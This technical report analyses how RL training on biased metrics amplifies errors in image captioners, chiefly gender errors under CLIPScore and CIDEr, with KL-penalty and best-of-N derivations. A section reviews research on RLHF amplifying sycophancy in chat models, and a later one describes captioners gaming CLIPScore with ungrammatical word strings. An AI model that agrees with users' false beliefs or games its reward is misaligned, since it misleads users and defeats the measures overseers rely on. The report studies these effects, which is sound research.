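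The five captions are an extreme case because they differ in only one word. If differences in content gave the scores a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap of 0.03 would be 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 2.04 in the table. So normalisation does the most harm when the samples otherwise have similar scores. This probably becomes more common as training proceeds, since RL tends to make a generator's samples more similar.

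Without the division, the size of the update again depends on the size of the gap. Sun, Wang and colleagues went further and raised the differences from the mean to a power above 1, which shrinks small advantages relative to large ones, and then normalised over the whole batch. FLUX.1 Dev, a large image generator, scored 0.67 on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their prompts, when trained this way, and 0.54 with ordinary GRPO training. The comparison covers all the changes together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the division. A power above 1 should also weaken a small consistent bias, as long as the batch contains larger differences in real quality.

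Another remedy, from Wang and colleagues, is to have a model compare the pictures in a group two at a time and reward each picture by the share of comparisons it wins. They describe win rates as robust to small biases, which is plausible if the biases are erratic, but a win rate doesn't reflect the margin of each win. If a comparison model always preferred a "man" caption to an otherwise equal "woman" caption, and split the remaining comparisons evenly, each "man" caption would have a win rate of 0.875 and each "woman" caption 0.25. After normalisation these are again +1.22 and −0.82.

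### Many updates without a penalty

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed what repeated updates do in an idealised setting. There is one input and a fixed list of possible outputs, each with its own adjustable number, and the steps are so small that training becomes a continuous flow. Without a KL penalty, the log-odds of two outputs $i$ and $j$ change at the rate

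$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the current probability of output $i$, $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average reward, and $t$ is training time. Their abstract describes the drift as linear in the reward difference, but in this formula it also depends on the probabilities. If there are only two captions, and "man" has probability $p$ and scores $b$ more than "woman", the log-odds of "man" rise at the rate $2p(1-p)b$.

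This rate is proportional to the gap and stays positive as long as the captioner produces both captions. The probability of "man" therefore approaches 1 for any positive gap, and the size of the gap affects only how long this takes. Starting from 6.3%, the probability reaches 50% at $t \approx 10.1/b$, so a gap one tenth as large takes ten times as long. Almost half of that time passes before the probability doubles to 12.6%. A short training run may therefore show hardly any change, even if longer training with the same setup would make the captioner produce "man" almost every time.

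In a slightly different idealization of training, the drift is exactly proportional to the reward difference. Sun, Wang and colleagues asked which small change to the probabilities raises the expected reward most for a given KL divergence from the current model. KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In the best such change, each probability changes in proportion to itself times its advantage. The log-odds of one output against another then change at a rate equal to their reward difference, whatever their probabilities, so after time $t$ a reward gap of $b$ has multiplied the odds by $\exp(bt)$.

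RL can also enlarge a generator's existing preference between two outputs that the metric scores equally. Suppose a captioner writes "man" 60% of the time, "woman" 30% and nonsense 10%, and a metric gives 1 to both sensible captions and 0 to nonsense. Both sensible captions have an advantage of 0.1, but Sinha and colleagues' formula multiplies it by each caption's probability, 0.6 for "man" and 0.3 for "woman". The odds of "man" against "woman" therefore rise, though the drift slows as the nonsense disappears. Sinha and colleagues also trained a program to move on a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. After training with GRPO, the program ended at the first in nearly 100% of cases.

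They conclude that such a collapse happens even if all rewards are equal, but under their formula, equal rewards make every advantage zero, so nothing drifts. The formula alone therefore can't explain the collapse on the grid. One possible cause is that runs ending at neither point earned less, which would have given both end points a positive advantage.

### The optimum with a penalty

Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the generator close to its base model. Write $P_0(y)$ for the base model's probability of output $y$ and $P(y)$ for the trained model's. The training objective becomes

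$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0), \qquad \text{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{P_0(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The optimisation strength $\beta$, unrelated to the regression coefficients in the last section, controls how much training favours a higher reward over a smaller divergence. The penalty's weight is $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty. Many papers use $\beta$ for the weight itself.

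This objective has an exact solution. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a short derivation, which starts by defining a candidate for the optimum:

$$P_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}, \qquad Z = \sum_y P_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log \frac{P_\beta(y)}{P_0(y)} + \log Z\right)$$

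Putting this into the objective cancels the terms with $P_0$, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, P_\beta)$$

The first part doesn't depend on the trained model. The second part is zero if $P$ equals $P_\beta$ and negative otherwise, so $P_\beta$ is the optimum.

The best trained model multiplies each base probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales. The ratio of two outputs' probabilities changes by a factor of $\exp(\beta(r_1 - r_2))$, because $Z$ cancels. If an error always adds the same amount $b$ to a caption's reward, and captions with and without it are otherwise alike, training multiplies the odds of the error by $\exp(\beta b)$. Idealised training without a penalty gives the same factor, with the training time in place of $\beta$. Stopping early and adding a penalty therefore have a similar effect, at least in theory.

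This example uses FIBER's error rate before any RL, 6.3%, and a gap of 0.03 in favour of the wrong caption. The odds of an error start at 0.063/0.937, or about 0.067.

| β | Penalty weight (1/β) | Odds multiplied by | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 0.37 | 1.08 | 6.8% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 20 | 57% |
| 200 | 0.005 | 403 | 96% |

The score gap is the same in every row, but the change would be hard to detect at low optimisation strength, while at high strength the captioner gets nearly every woman wrong. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing the optimisation strength as well as the gap, and training without a penalty has no $\beta$ to look up.

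The assumption of a uniform gap doesn't hold for CLIPScore, whose bias varies from picture to picture. Suppose the gap is +0.03 for half of the pictures and −0.03 for the other half, so that it averages zero. At $\beta = 2.7$ the changes in the two halves nearly cancel, and the overall error rate stays at 6.3%. At $\beta = 50$ the error rate rises to 23% in one half and falls to 1.5% in the other, which makes the overall rate about 12%. Strong optimisation can therefore double the errors even when the bias averages zero, because an error rate of 6.3% can rise much further than it can fall.

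The example also assumes that the captioner is equally unsure about every picture. If it instead chose the wrong caption half the time for about 12.6% of pictures and never for the rest, its error rate before training would still be 6.3%. But training couldn't raise that rate above 12.6%, even if the metric favoured the wrong caption for every picture, because the captioner would never produce a wrong caption for the other pictures that training could reinforce. At $\beta = 50$ the error rate would be about 10% instead of 23%.

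### Why a weak penalty gives concentrated outputs

The same exponential can also make a generator's outputs less varied. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect using the ratio of two outputs' probabilities. The ratio grows exponentially with the difference in reward, so with a penalty weight of 0.001 the optimal generator in effect produces a single output. At that weight, the gap of 0.03 would multiply the odds by $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion.

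GX-Chen and colleagues also found that when two outputs have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the base model, whatever the strength of the penalty. If the base model writes "man" twice as often as "woman" and the metric scores them equally, the model at the optimum will still write "man" twice as often, even with a weaker penalty. This is consistent with the drift that Sinha and colleagues found under equal rewards, because their formula describes the path of training without a penalty, while GX-Chen and colleagues describe the end point with one.

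GX-Chen and colleagues argue that when the penalty is weak, outputs lose variety because the optimum of the objective itself has little variety. Researchers had often blamed the training algorithm instead, perhaps for exploring too little, but on this account a better algorithm would only reach that optimum more reliably. The same argument applies to metric bias. If the highest-scoring captions contain an error, a more accurate optimiser will produce the error more often.

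Real training may concentrate probability even more than the optimum does. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, point out that the penalty acts only through outputs that the generator still samples. Once an output has disappeared from the samples, no update brings it back, even if the optimum would give it some probability. Their title refers to the case where the penalty's weight shrinks to zero and all probability ends up on the highest-scoring output. Shen and colleagues' toy example approached the same limit, except that here the base model still matters in one respect: an output with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

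### The general condition for amplification

Shapira and colleagues used the exponential optimum to work out when training makes any feature more common, without assuming a uniform gap. Their subject was chat models that agree with users' mistakes (sycophancy), but the mathematics applies equally to captions. Let $g(y)$ be a number that describes a feature of the output, such as 1 for a gender error and 0 otherwise. Then

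$$\mathbb{E}_{P_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}_{P_0}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)$$

The left side is the change in the average of $g$, so the feature becomes more common when the covariance on the right is positive and less common when it is negative. The covariance is positive if, among the base model's outputs, those with the feature tend to have larger values of $e^{\beta r}$.

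For a feature that an output either has or lacks, the formula becomes

$$\text{change} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the base model's rate of the feature, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base outputs that have it, and $m_0$ is the average over those that lack it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is greatest, at 0.25, when the base model is undecided. It is 0.059 for a rate of 6.3% and 0.0099 for a rate of 1%.

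When $\beta$ is small, the change is roughly $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the ordinary score gap, which is the difference in average reward between outputs with and without the feature. In the numerical example, this approximation gives a frequency of 6.8% at $\beta = 2.7$, correct to one decimal place, but only 15% at $\beta = 50$, where the exact answer is 23%. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the covariance between the feature and the reward, averaged over inputs, is positive, then the feature becomes more common for all strengths $\beta$ up to some limit. The theorem gives no value for that limit.

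They also treat best-of-N, which samples N outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $U(y)$ be the share of base outputs that score no higher than $y$. If no two outputs tie, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[g] = N\,\text{Cov}_{P_0}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

This formula uses only ranks, so the size of a score gap matters only if it changes the ranking. If every wrong caption outscores every right one, the selected caption is right only when all N samples are right. An error rate of 6.3% then becomes 23% with four samples and 65% with sixteen, whether the gap is 0.03 or 0.0003. This helps explain why HPSv2's tiny average gap was enough to affect skin tone in Xu's best-of-four selections.

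### When a biased reward does not amplify

Training on a biased metric can leave the outputs unchanged, or even improve them. The simplest case is a base model that is already certain. If it never calls this particular woman a man, $p(1-p)$ is zero and a higher score for "man" has no effect. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about chat models that are confident in their knowledge whatever the user believes.

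The formulas also depend on the outputs the base model produces, which may differ in more than the one word that paired audits change. Suppose the base model's captions with "man" are also vaguer or less accurate than those with "woman", perhaps because it makes both kinds of mistakes on blurred pictures. The metric may then give them a lower average score, even though it scores "man" higher when the captions are otherwise identical, and weak optimisation would make the gender error less common. Training can also make a feature more common even though the metric ignores it, if the feature tends to occur in outputs that score well for other reasons.

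Strong optimisation can even reverse the direction of the change. In an example by Shapira and colleagues, outputs with the feature always score 1, while those without it usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. Suppose that 10% of the outputs without the feature score 3, so their average is 0.3, and that the base model produces the feature half of the time. The feature's share rises to 55% at $\beta = 0.5$, but falls to 48% at $\beta = 1$ and 15% at $\beta = 2$, because the exponential gives increasing weight to the few outputs that score 3. From the average scores alone, one would expect the share to keep growing. Auditors of heavily trained generators should therefore check which outputs score highest, as well as the averages.

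Developers can also change the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculate what penalty on the feature would exactly cancel the amplification. This report discusses other corrected rewards later.

### A test with agreeing and correcting replies

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the score gap predicts the direction of the change. In some of their conversations, the user asks a factual question and suggests a false answer. For example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, then adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges a previous answer by asking "Are you sure?"

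For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 replies, telling the model to support the user's view in 64 of them and to correct it in the other 64. They scored the replies with public reward models trained on human preferences. The corrections had the higher average score for most prompts, but the agreeing replies scored higher for roughly 30 to 40% of them. This share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

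They then divided the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-N to a different chat model that had not yet gone through RL. Larger values of N produced more agreement with the false belief where the gap favoured agreement, and less where it favoured correction. The theory predicts this pattern if the gap holds for the outputs being selected from. The experiment also showed that a gap measured on one model's replies carried over to another's, which is necessary for an audit to be useful before training.

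The 30 to 40% figure is less certain. The instructions to agree and to correct may also have changed the tone of the replies, and a reward model could score an encouraging tone higher than a critical one regardless of the facts. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. The best-of-N result doesn't depend on such instructions, but a model's agreeing replies may be more encouraging even without them. So the gap predicts what happens to agreement, but it doesn't establish that the reward models give these replies higher scores because they agree.

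They also compared the starting model with a published version of it that had gone through RL, and the RL version agreed with false beliefs more often. This can happen even though the measured gap favoured correction for most prompts, because the overall change also depends on the size of the gaps and on how undecided the model is on each prompt. The comparison is weaker evidence than the best-of-N test because it covers a single pair of models from another project.

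### What maximum likelihood does instead

Maximum likelihood training has a different kind of optimum. Suppose that annotators call the snowboarder in a certain kind of picture "man" 60% of the time and "person" 40% of the time. Write $f(y)$ for these frequencies. Per example, the MLE objective is

$$\sum_y f(y) \log P(y) = \sum_y f(y) \log f(y) - \text{KL}(f \,\|\, P)$$

Only the last term depends on the generator, and it is zero when $P = f$. A generator that fits perfectly therefore writes "man" 60% of the time and "person" 40% of the time. It copies whatever bias the annotators had, including wrong guesses about gender, but this objective does not push it to exaggerate that bias. RL without a penalty would give all the probability to whichever word scores higher.

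The difference comes from how the two methods update the captioner. Rennie and colleagues note that the policy gradient treats the captioner's own samples as if they were correct answers and weights them by their reward. In MLE, people write the correct answers, which stay the same throughout training. If "man" becomes too probable, training on the references with "person" lowers its probability. In RL, a more probable "man" also appears more often among the samples, and only the reward or the penalty can lower its probability.

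Real generators trained with MLE don't fit their data perfectly, however, and they can exaggerate patterns in it. In 2017, Zhao, Wang and colleagues reported in *Men Also Like Shopping* that models trained to label the activities and people in photographs made stronger gender associations than their training data contained, such as the one between women and cooking. This can happen even if a model's probabilities are right. A captioner that gives "man" a probability of 60% and always picks the most probable word will write "man" every time. RL changes the probabilities, but the captions also depend on how words are chosen from them, so a comparison of captioners before and after RL should use the same method of choosing words for both.

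## Gender errors in captions: maximum likelihood, CLIPScore, CIDEr and both together

Qiu and colleagues compared how often four versions of one captioner got a person's gender wrong. One was the base model, trained by maximum likelihood, and the other three were fine-tuned on CLIPScore, on CIDEr and on the sum of the two. The captioner was FIBER, from *Coarse-to-Fine Vision-Language Pre-training with Fusion in the Backbone* (Dou, Kamath and colleagues, 2022). FIBER had first learned to connect pictures and text from about 4 million images, and then learned to write captions by maximum likelihood training on COCO.

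For the RL stage, Qiu and colleagues used minimum risk training with five sampled captions per picture. They trained for one pass over PAO-EvalBias, the picture collection from the metric audit, or three passes over COCO. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, was 0.000001. FIBER's MLE training had used up to 50 times that rate for the main parts of the network.

If Qiu and colleagues kept FIBER's batch size of 512 pictures, one pass over all of PAO-EvalBias takes only about 180 updates. They mention no KL penalty, so the captioner probably stayed close to its base model because the updates were few and small. RL still clearly improved the metric it was trained on. Training on CIDEr raised FIBER's CIDEr score on COCO from 128.6 to 142.2, and Dou and colleagues had earlier raised it from 128.4 to 142.8 in the same way.

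### How the errors are counted

The counting method comes from Hendricks and colleagues and is described in a survey by Berger and colleagues. A program searches each caption for words on a male list and a female list, then compares the result with the picture's label. In PAO-EvalBias, the label comes from the phrase used to find the picture, such as "a woman who is a dentist". In COCO, it comes from the reference captions. A picture is labeled "woman" if at least one reference contains a female word and none contains a male word, and the rule for "man" is the reverse. Qiu and colleagues dropped pictures whose references contain both male and female words, and checked the captions by hand to make sure the errors were real.

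The manual check matters because the labels are sometimes wrong. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, labelled COCO pictures of single people by the same rule and had three people check 400 of the labels. The labels were right for 92% of the "women" and 95% of the "men", and in most of the other cases the person's gender was too hard to see. Without the check, bad labels alone could produce more apparent errors than FIBER makes on COCO.

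A caption such as "a person reading" never counts as a gender error, so the error rate depends partly on how often the captioner names a gender. Suppose a captioner names a gender in 80% of its captions and is wrong in 6.3% of all captions. If training made it name a gender in 86.4% of captions, and the same share of those captions were wrong as before, its error rate would rise to 6.8% even though it had become no worse at telling men from women.

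The COCO rule also leaves out every picture for which all the annotators wrote "person" or "skier". Some of these pictures show people whose gender nobody can see. A captioner that writes "man" for them is guessing, but the count does not include these guesses.

### CLIPScore on FIBER's own mistakes

Before the RL experiment, Qiu and colleagues tested whether CLIPScore would help someone choose the captioner with fewer gender errors. They made a corrected copy of FIBER's captions. If a caption for a picture of a woman contained "man" and no female word, they changed "man" to "woman", and they did the reverse for pictures of men. They left out captions that this rule couldn't repair.

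CLIPScore gave the original caption, with the error, the higher score in 53.7% of cases. Qiu and colleagues describe this as a share of the images in PAO-EvalBias, but it must be a share of the captions that the rule changed. FIBER gets the gender wrong in only 6.3% of its captions, and the two copies of every other caption are identical, so their scores would tie. The shares for the two copies add up to 100%, so the comparison included no ties.

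The erroneous caption scored higher than the corrected one in 54.8% of cases for professions and 55.9% for activities, but 39.7% for objects. The average CLIPScore was 66.2 for both versions (here and below, CLIPScores are multiplied by 100). The erroneous captions averaged 0.6 points higher for activities, and the corrected ones averaged 2.4 points higher for objects.

CLIPScore is nearly useless for catching FIBER's gender errors, but it doesn't strongly favour them. These are also hard cases, chosen because FIBER got them wrong. The face may be hidden or the setting misleading, and CLIP may have trouble with the same pictures. For training, the averages matter more than the win rate, because gentle RL changes the frequency of an error roughly in proportion to the score gap. An average gap of about zero suggests a small overall effect.

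On COCO the averages were again almost equal, at 76.3 for the original captions and 76.2 for the corrected ones, but the correction raised CIDEr from 132.2 to 147.0. Part of that rise follows from the labelling rule, because when a picture is labelled "woman", the word "woman" usually matches a reference and "man" never can. This is a weaker form of the guarantee that gave the n-gram metrics their 0% in the audit.

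### Training on CLIPScore with PAO-EvalBias

Training FIBER on CLIPScore raised its average CLIPScore on PAO-EvalBias from 69.7 to 72.7, and gender errors rose from 6.3% to 6.8% of captions. The confidence intervals for the error rate, 6.07% to 6.52% before training and 6.58% to 7.03% after, don't overlap, so the choice of pictures probably doesn't explain the rise. In the idealised example with a uniform gap of 0.03, a rise of this size required an optimisation strength of only 2.7.

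Qiu and colleagues also counted the concepts for which FIBER's error rate differs significantly between men and women. The share of these concepts rose from 58.6% to 61.3%, about five more out of nearly 180. This count adds little information beyond the error rates, because a small change can move a concept near the significance threshold across it.

The increase in errors is good evidence that this captioner got worse on this measure, but weaker evidence that CLIPScore's gender bias was the cause, since RL may simply have made the captioner more certain or more inclined to name a gender. Qiu and colleagues did not run the CIDEr control on PAO-EvalBias, because the collection has no human-written captions. They also don't report how many captions named a gender before and after training.

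Breaking down the new errors by concept would be another useful check. If the captioner picked up CLIPScore's bias, errors on women should have increased mainly for concepts where CLIPScore favours "man", such as plumbers, and errors on men mainly for concepts where it favours "woman". Qiu and colleagues audited the metric and the captioner on the same concepts, so they have the data for this, but they report only the totals.

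The paper also doesn't say whether FIBER was tested on its training pictures. Neither the main text nor the appendices mention splitting PAO-EvalBias into training and test sets. The widths of the confidence intervals are consistent with about 45,000 to 48,000 pictures, or half the collection. Perhaps the researchers held out half, or counted only some kinds of caption. If they tested on the training pictures, the effect on new ones could be smaller.

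They also don't report repeated runs. Their intervals come from resampling the pictures, so they show how much the error rate depends on the test set, but not how much it would change if someone trained FIBER again with different random samples. With one run per reward, a difference between two captioners may be partly due to chance in training.

### Four versions on COCO

COCO has references, so Qiu and colleagues could compare all four versions there:

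| Training | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Gender errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE only | 75.4 | 128.6 | 1.4% |
| RL on CLIPScore | 77.6 | 130.9 | 1.6% |
| RL on CIDEr | 75.3 | 142.2 | 1.2% |
| RL on CLIPScore + CIDEr | 76.6 | 143.4 | 1.3% |

The error rates are in the order one would expect if CLIPScore passes on a bias and CIDEr counteracts it, but the numbers of errors are small. Judging from the confidence intervals for the first two rows, about 2,300 to 2,600 test pictures had a gender label, so the four error rates correspond to roughly 34, 39, 29 and 32 wrong captions.

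The claim that training on CLIPScore increased errors on COCO therefore depends on about five captions. The paper's text describes the increase as significant at the 5% level, but the table that reports it marks other changes as significant and not this one. The intervals, 0.92% to 1.88% and 1.12% to 2.08%, overlap for most of their length.

Overlapping intervals don't show whether the increase is real, because both versions captioned the same pictures, and comparing them picture by picture is a more sensitive test. But even that test would give only weak evidence of an increase in the most favourable case, where training created five new errors and corrected none. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way one time in 16, so it was right to leave the increase unmarked in the table.

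The difference between using CLIPScore alone and CIDEr alone as the reward is larger, at about ten captions. It would be significant in a picture-by-picture test if no more than about five captions differed in the opposite direction, but Qiu and colleagues report no such test. The combined reward's error rate of 1.3% is too close to all the other rates to establish that it reduces errors.

The CIDEr column is another reason for caution. The version trained on the sum scores 1.2 points higher on CIDEr than the version trained on CIDEr alone, and it also has the best score on each of the other n-gram metrics. CLIPScore may have supplied a helpful extra signal. But one would expect training on CIDEr alone to give the highest CIDEr, so the difference may also be variation between runs. If runs vary that much, they can easily vary by a few gender errors.

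At this training length, RL on CLIPScore did not make the captions worse overall. CIDEr, which was not part of that version's reward, rose by 2.3 points.

PAO-EvalBias has enough pictures to detect a small change, but only one reward was tested on it. More than one reward was tested on COCO, but the captions there contain too few errors for a small change to be detectable.

### Does CIDEr teach the right word?

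Qiu and colleagues explain the result for CIDEr by saying that it rewards word-by-word accuracy, whereas CLIPScore measures the overall similarity of text and picture. Strictly speaking, minimum risk training doesn't reward individual words. It gives each sampled caption a single score and makes the whole caption more or less probable. But the argument still makes sense over many pictures, because CIDEr favours the gender word that the references contain, so RL should make the right word more common.

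That version predicts fewer gender errors after RL on CIDEr, which Tang and colleagues tested. They compared four older captioners after MLE with versions of the same captioners trained further on CIDEr by the self-critical method. The test set had 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, chosen so that most kinds of object appeared about equally often with women and men. The table gives the percentages of captions with the wrong gender word and with no gender word, before and after RL.

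| Captioner | Women: wrong | Men: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 14.8 → 20.7 | 10.3 → 6.8 | 24.7 → 17.7 | 25.4 → 21.3 |
| LRCN | 16.8 → 11.3 | 11.2 → 15.5 | 21.6 → 20.6 | 24.0 → 23.9 |
| Att2in | 16.3 → 19.7 | 6.5 → 6.2 | 22.1 → 18.5 | 23.3 → 20.0 |
| TopDown | 9.0 → 15.1 | 7.4 → 7.5 | 25.5 → 15.8 | 29.0 → 19.1 |

Errors on women increased substantially for three of the four captioners. On the ordinary COCO test set, the overall error rate also rose for three captioners (from 7.8% to 9.1% for TopDown, for example) and fell only for FC. All four had a higher CIDEr after training.

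This may be because neutral captions became rarer for every captioner and both genders, though the change was small for LRCN. Correct gender words became more common in seven of the eight comparisons, so RL on CIDEr encouraged the words that annotators use. It also led the captioners to name a gender when they were likely to be wrong.

A simple calculation shows how CIDEr can reward such guesses. Suppose a captioner is 60% sure that a blurred figure is a man, and annotators describe such figures with the correct gender word 80% of the time and "person" otherwise. Ignoring the extra weight CIDEr gives to rarer words, "man" will match an average of 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the references, and "person" only 20%. A wrong gender word earns no match but has no further penalty, so the captioner scores best on average by guessing "man", even though the guess will be wrong 40% of the time.

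COCO has about three pictures of men for every picture of a woman, so a captioner that is unsure will usually guess "man". This fits the higher error rates on women for FC, Att2in and TopDown, but it doesn't explain why LRCN moved in the opposite direction. More guessing also doesn't fully explain TopDown's result, because among its captions of women that named a gender, the share that were wrong rose from 12% to 18%.

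Made-up objects provide a similar test of the word-by-word argument. If training on CIDEr made each word more accurate, fewer captions should mention an object missing from the picture after RL. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) counted such captions and found that they became more common for three of five captioners, rising from 8.4% to 13.6% for TopDown. One captioner improved slightly and one stayed the same. In one example, a caption that mentioned a non-existent bench had a CIDEr score of 0.87, while one that didn't mention it had 0.54. The paper suggests that CIDEr penalises made-up objects too little. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) also reports that self-critical training on CIDEr raises caption scores but makes made-up objects more common.

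These results are not independent of the gender results. The four captioners that Tang and colleagues trained on CIDEr are probably the same models as four in the earlier study, because their CIDEr scores are identical both before and after RL.

FIBER's errors may not have increased because it is a much stronger captioner. It got 1.4% of genders wrong on COCO after MLE, while the four older captioners got 8% to 11% wrong on a similar count. When a captioner's predictions are rarely uncertain, it seldom has to guess, so RL on CIDEr may mostly reinforce correct words. If so, the effect of RL on gender errors depends on the base model as well as the metric. CIDEr also penalizes such errors only slightly. AdapAtt, another captioner in the study by Tang and colleagues, described 26.8% of the women as men and still had a higher CIDEr score than several captioners with far fewer such errors.

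### Later ways of measuring the bias

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the four-way comparison with a newer captioner. Papers such as *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) cite the original mostly for its finding about the metric. Newer work on captioning has changed how researchers measure gender bias, which affects how to interpret the FIBER results.

Researchers now often report how frequently captions name a gender, which the FIBER experiment did not. *BioPro* (2025) uses 3,410 COCO pictures in which a person's gender is unclear, for instance because they are seen from behind, and calculates the share of captions that use a gendered word anyway. Running this test before and after RL would directly measure whether RL makes the model guess gender more often.

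*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) shows how easily this share changes. Idefics3, a model that takes pictures and text as input, named a gender in 89% of its captions of men and 94% of its captions of women. Adding two examples to the prompt, without retraining the model, lowered these shares to about 75% and 85%. Changes of this size could easily hide a half-point rise in gender errors or be mistaken for one.

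A caption can also be biased when its gender word is correct. *Societal Bias in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) argues that a measure of bias should therefore cover the whole caption. One way is to hide the gender words and train a classifier to predict the gender from the remaining words. If the classifier is more accurate on the captioner's captions than on human ones, the captioner describes men and women more differently than people do.

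In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) developed this idea into a measure that separates seeing a knife and writing "woman" from seeing a woman and writing "knife". It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the captioner is more biased than the human captions. For BLIP, a widely used captioner, the tendency to infer gender from objects rose from 0.10 to 0.33 when the researchers blacked out the box around the person. They left PAO-EvalBias out of their study because its template captions don't resemble what people write. No two of their 13 captioners differ only in RL, so the results don't show how training on a metric affects this tendency.

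The surroundings in a photograph also complicate tests for gender bias. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, studied four photograph collections used to measure gender bias, including one from COCO. A simple classifier given only a list of the objects in a COCO picture predicted the person's gender correctly 76% of the time, against 50% by chance. However, the lists can include clothes such as skirts, which people use in judging gender.

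They then edited the pictures in ways that did not affect how people recognised gender, and measured the bias again. For models that answer questions, they measured the difference in "Yes" answers between pictures of men and women to questions such as "Is this person selfish?" Lightly blurring the background changed this difference by 166% for one model, LLaVA-OneVision, on the COCO pictures. Such percentages can overstate the effect, because a tiny difference that reverses direction counts as a change of more than 100%. For several versions of CLIP, they measured how unevenly men and women appeared among the 1,000 pictures that best matched a neutral prompt. Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed this measure by 7% to 15% on COCO, while changing the brightness had almost no effect.

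These tests used questions and image search, not caption errors, but they are relevant to PAO-EvalBias. Its pictures of male and female chefs come from separate web searches and may show different kitchens, clothes and poses, so a difference in accuracy between the two groups may not be due to gender alone. This applies to both the audit of CLIPScore and the count of concepts on which FIBER is biased.

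The rise from 6.3% to 6.8% is less vulnerable to this problem if Qiu and colleagues tested both versions on the same pictures, as the comparison implies. But the rise can't show whether the new errors come from how FIBER processes the person or the setting. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues recommend reporting how much a bias score changes under edits like theirs. For FIBER, that would mean captioning the pictures again with blurred backgrounds, using the versions from before and after RL, to see whether training on CLIPScore makes the captioner depend more on the setting.

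## What longer training on one metric does to captions and translations

FIBER's training on CLIPScore was brief and left the captions readable. Two studies from 2022 and 2023, one on captions and one on translations, trained generators on a single metric for much longer and exposed biases unrelated to gender or race. CLIPScore gave high scores to strings of words that no person would write, and BLEURT gave them to a few sentences that didn't fit any source text.

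### Captions trained on CLIPScore alone

In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho and colleagues trained a captioner on COCO by maximum likelihood for 15 epochs (passes over the training data), then trained versions of it for another 25 epochs by the self-critical method, each with a different reward. The table gives CLIPScores on their original scale, not multiplied by 100. The last column shows how often a CLIP-based search engine returned the right picture first when given the caption as a query.

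| Training | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Right picture found first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE only | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| RL on CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| RL on CLIPScore | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| RL on CIDEr + CLIPScore | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4% |
| RL on CLIPScore + grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% |

RL on CLIPScore alone raised CLIPScore by 0.102, almost five times the gain for FIBER, but the captions became ungrammatical. The caption for a zebra in the snow ends with "near a brick wall area area with grey stance position stance". All seven sample captions in the paper end in similar strings of words, such as "motion", "stance" and "position", whether the picture shows boats, elephants or a plate of pasta. The paper doesn't explain why these particular words raise the score. Ungrammatical captions can still score well because CLIP's training hardly depended on grammar, as content words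 are nearly always enough to match captions with images.

The word salad does contain information about the pictures. Cho and colleagues also had annotators write long, detailed captions for 1,000 pictures. Measured against these, the CLIPScore-trained captioner had a CIDEr of 13.9, slightly above the MLE model's 13.5. A search engine built on CLIP also identified pictures more often from the CLIPScore-trained model's captions than from human captions (42.5% against 29.5%). This is weaker evidence, because the search engine is insensitive to grammar for the same reason that CLIPScore is.

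Adding CIDEr to the reward kept the language intact but lost most of the gain in CLIPScore. The model trained on both is almost the same as the one trained on CIDEr alone, probably because CIDEr varies much more from caption to caption and so dominates the sum.

The grammar score was a more targeted repair. Cho and colleagues took reference captions and repeated, removed, inserted, swapped or shuffled words at random. They then trained CLIP's text encoder, with a small network on top, to tell the originals from the damaged copies. The network's output $g(c)$ estimates the probability that caption $c$ is grammatical, and the reward becomes

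$$R(c) = 2 \times \text{CLIPScore}(c) + g(c)$$

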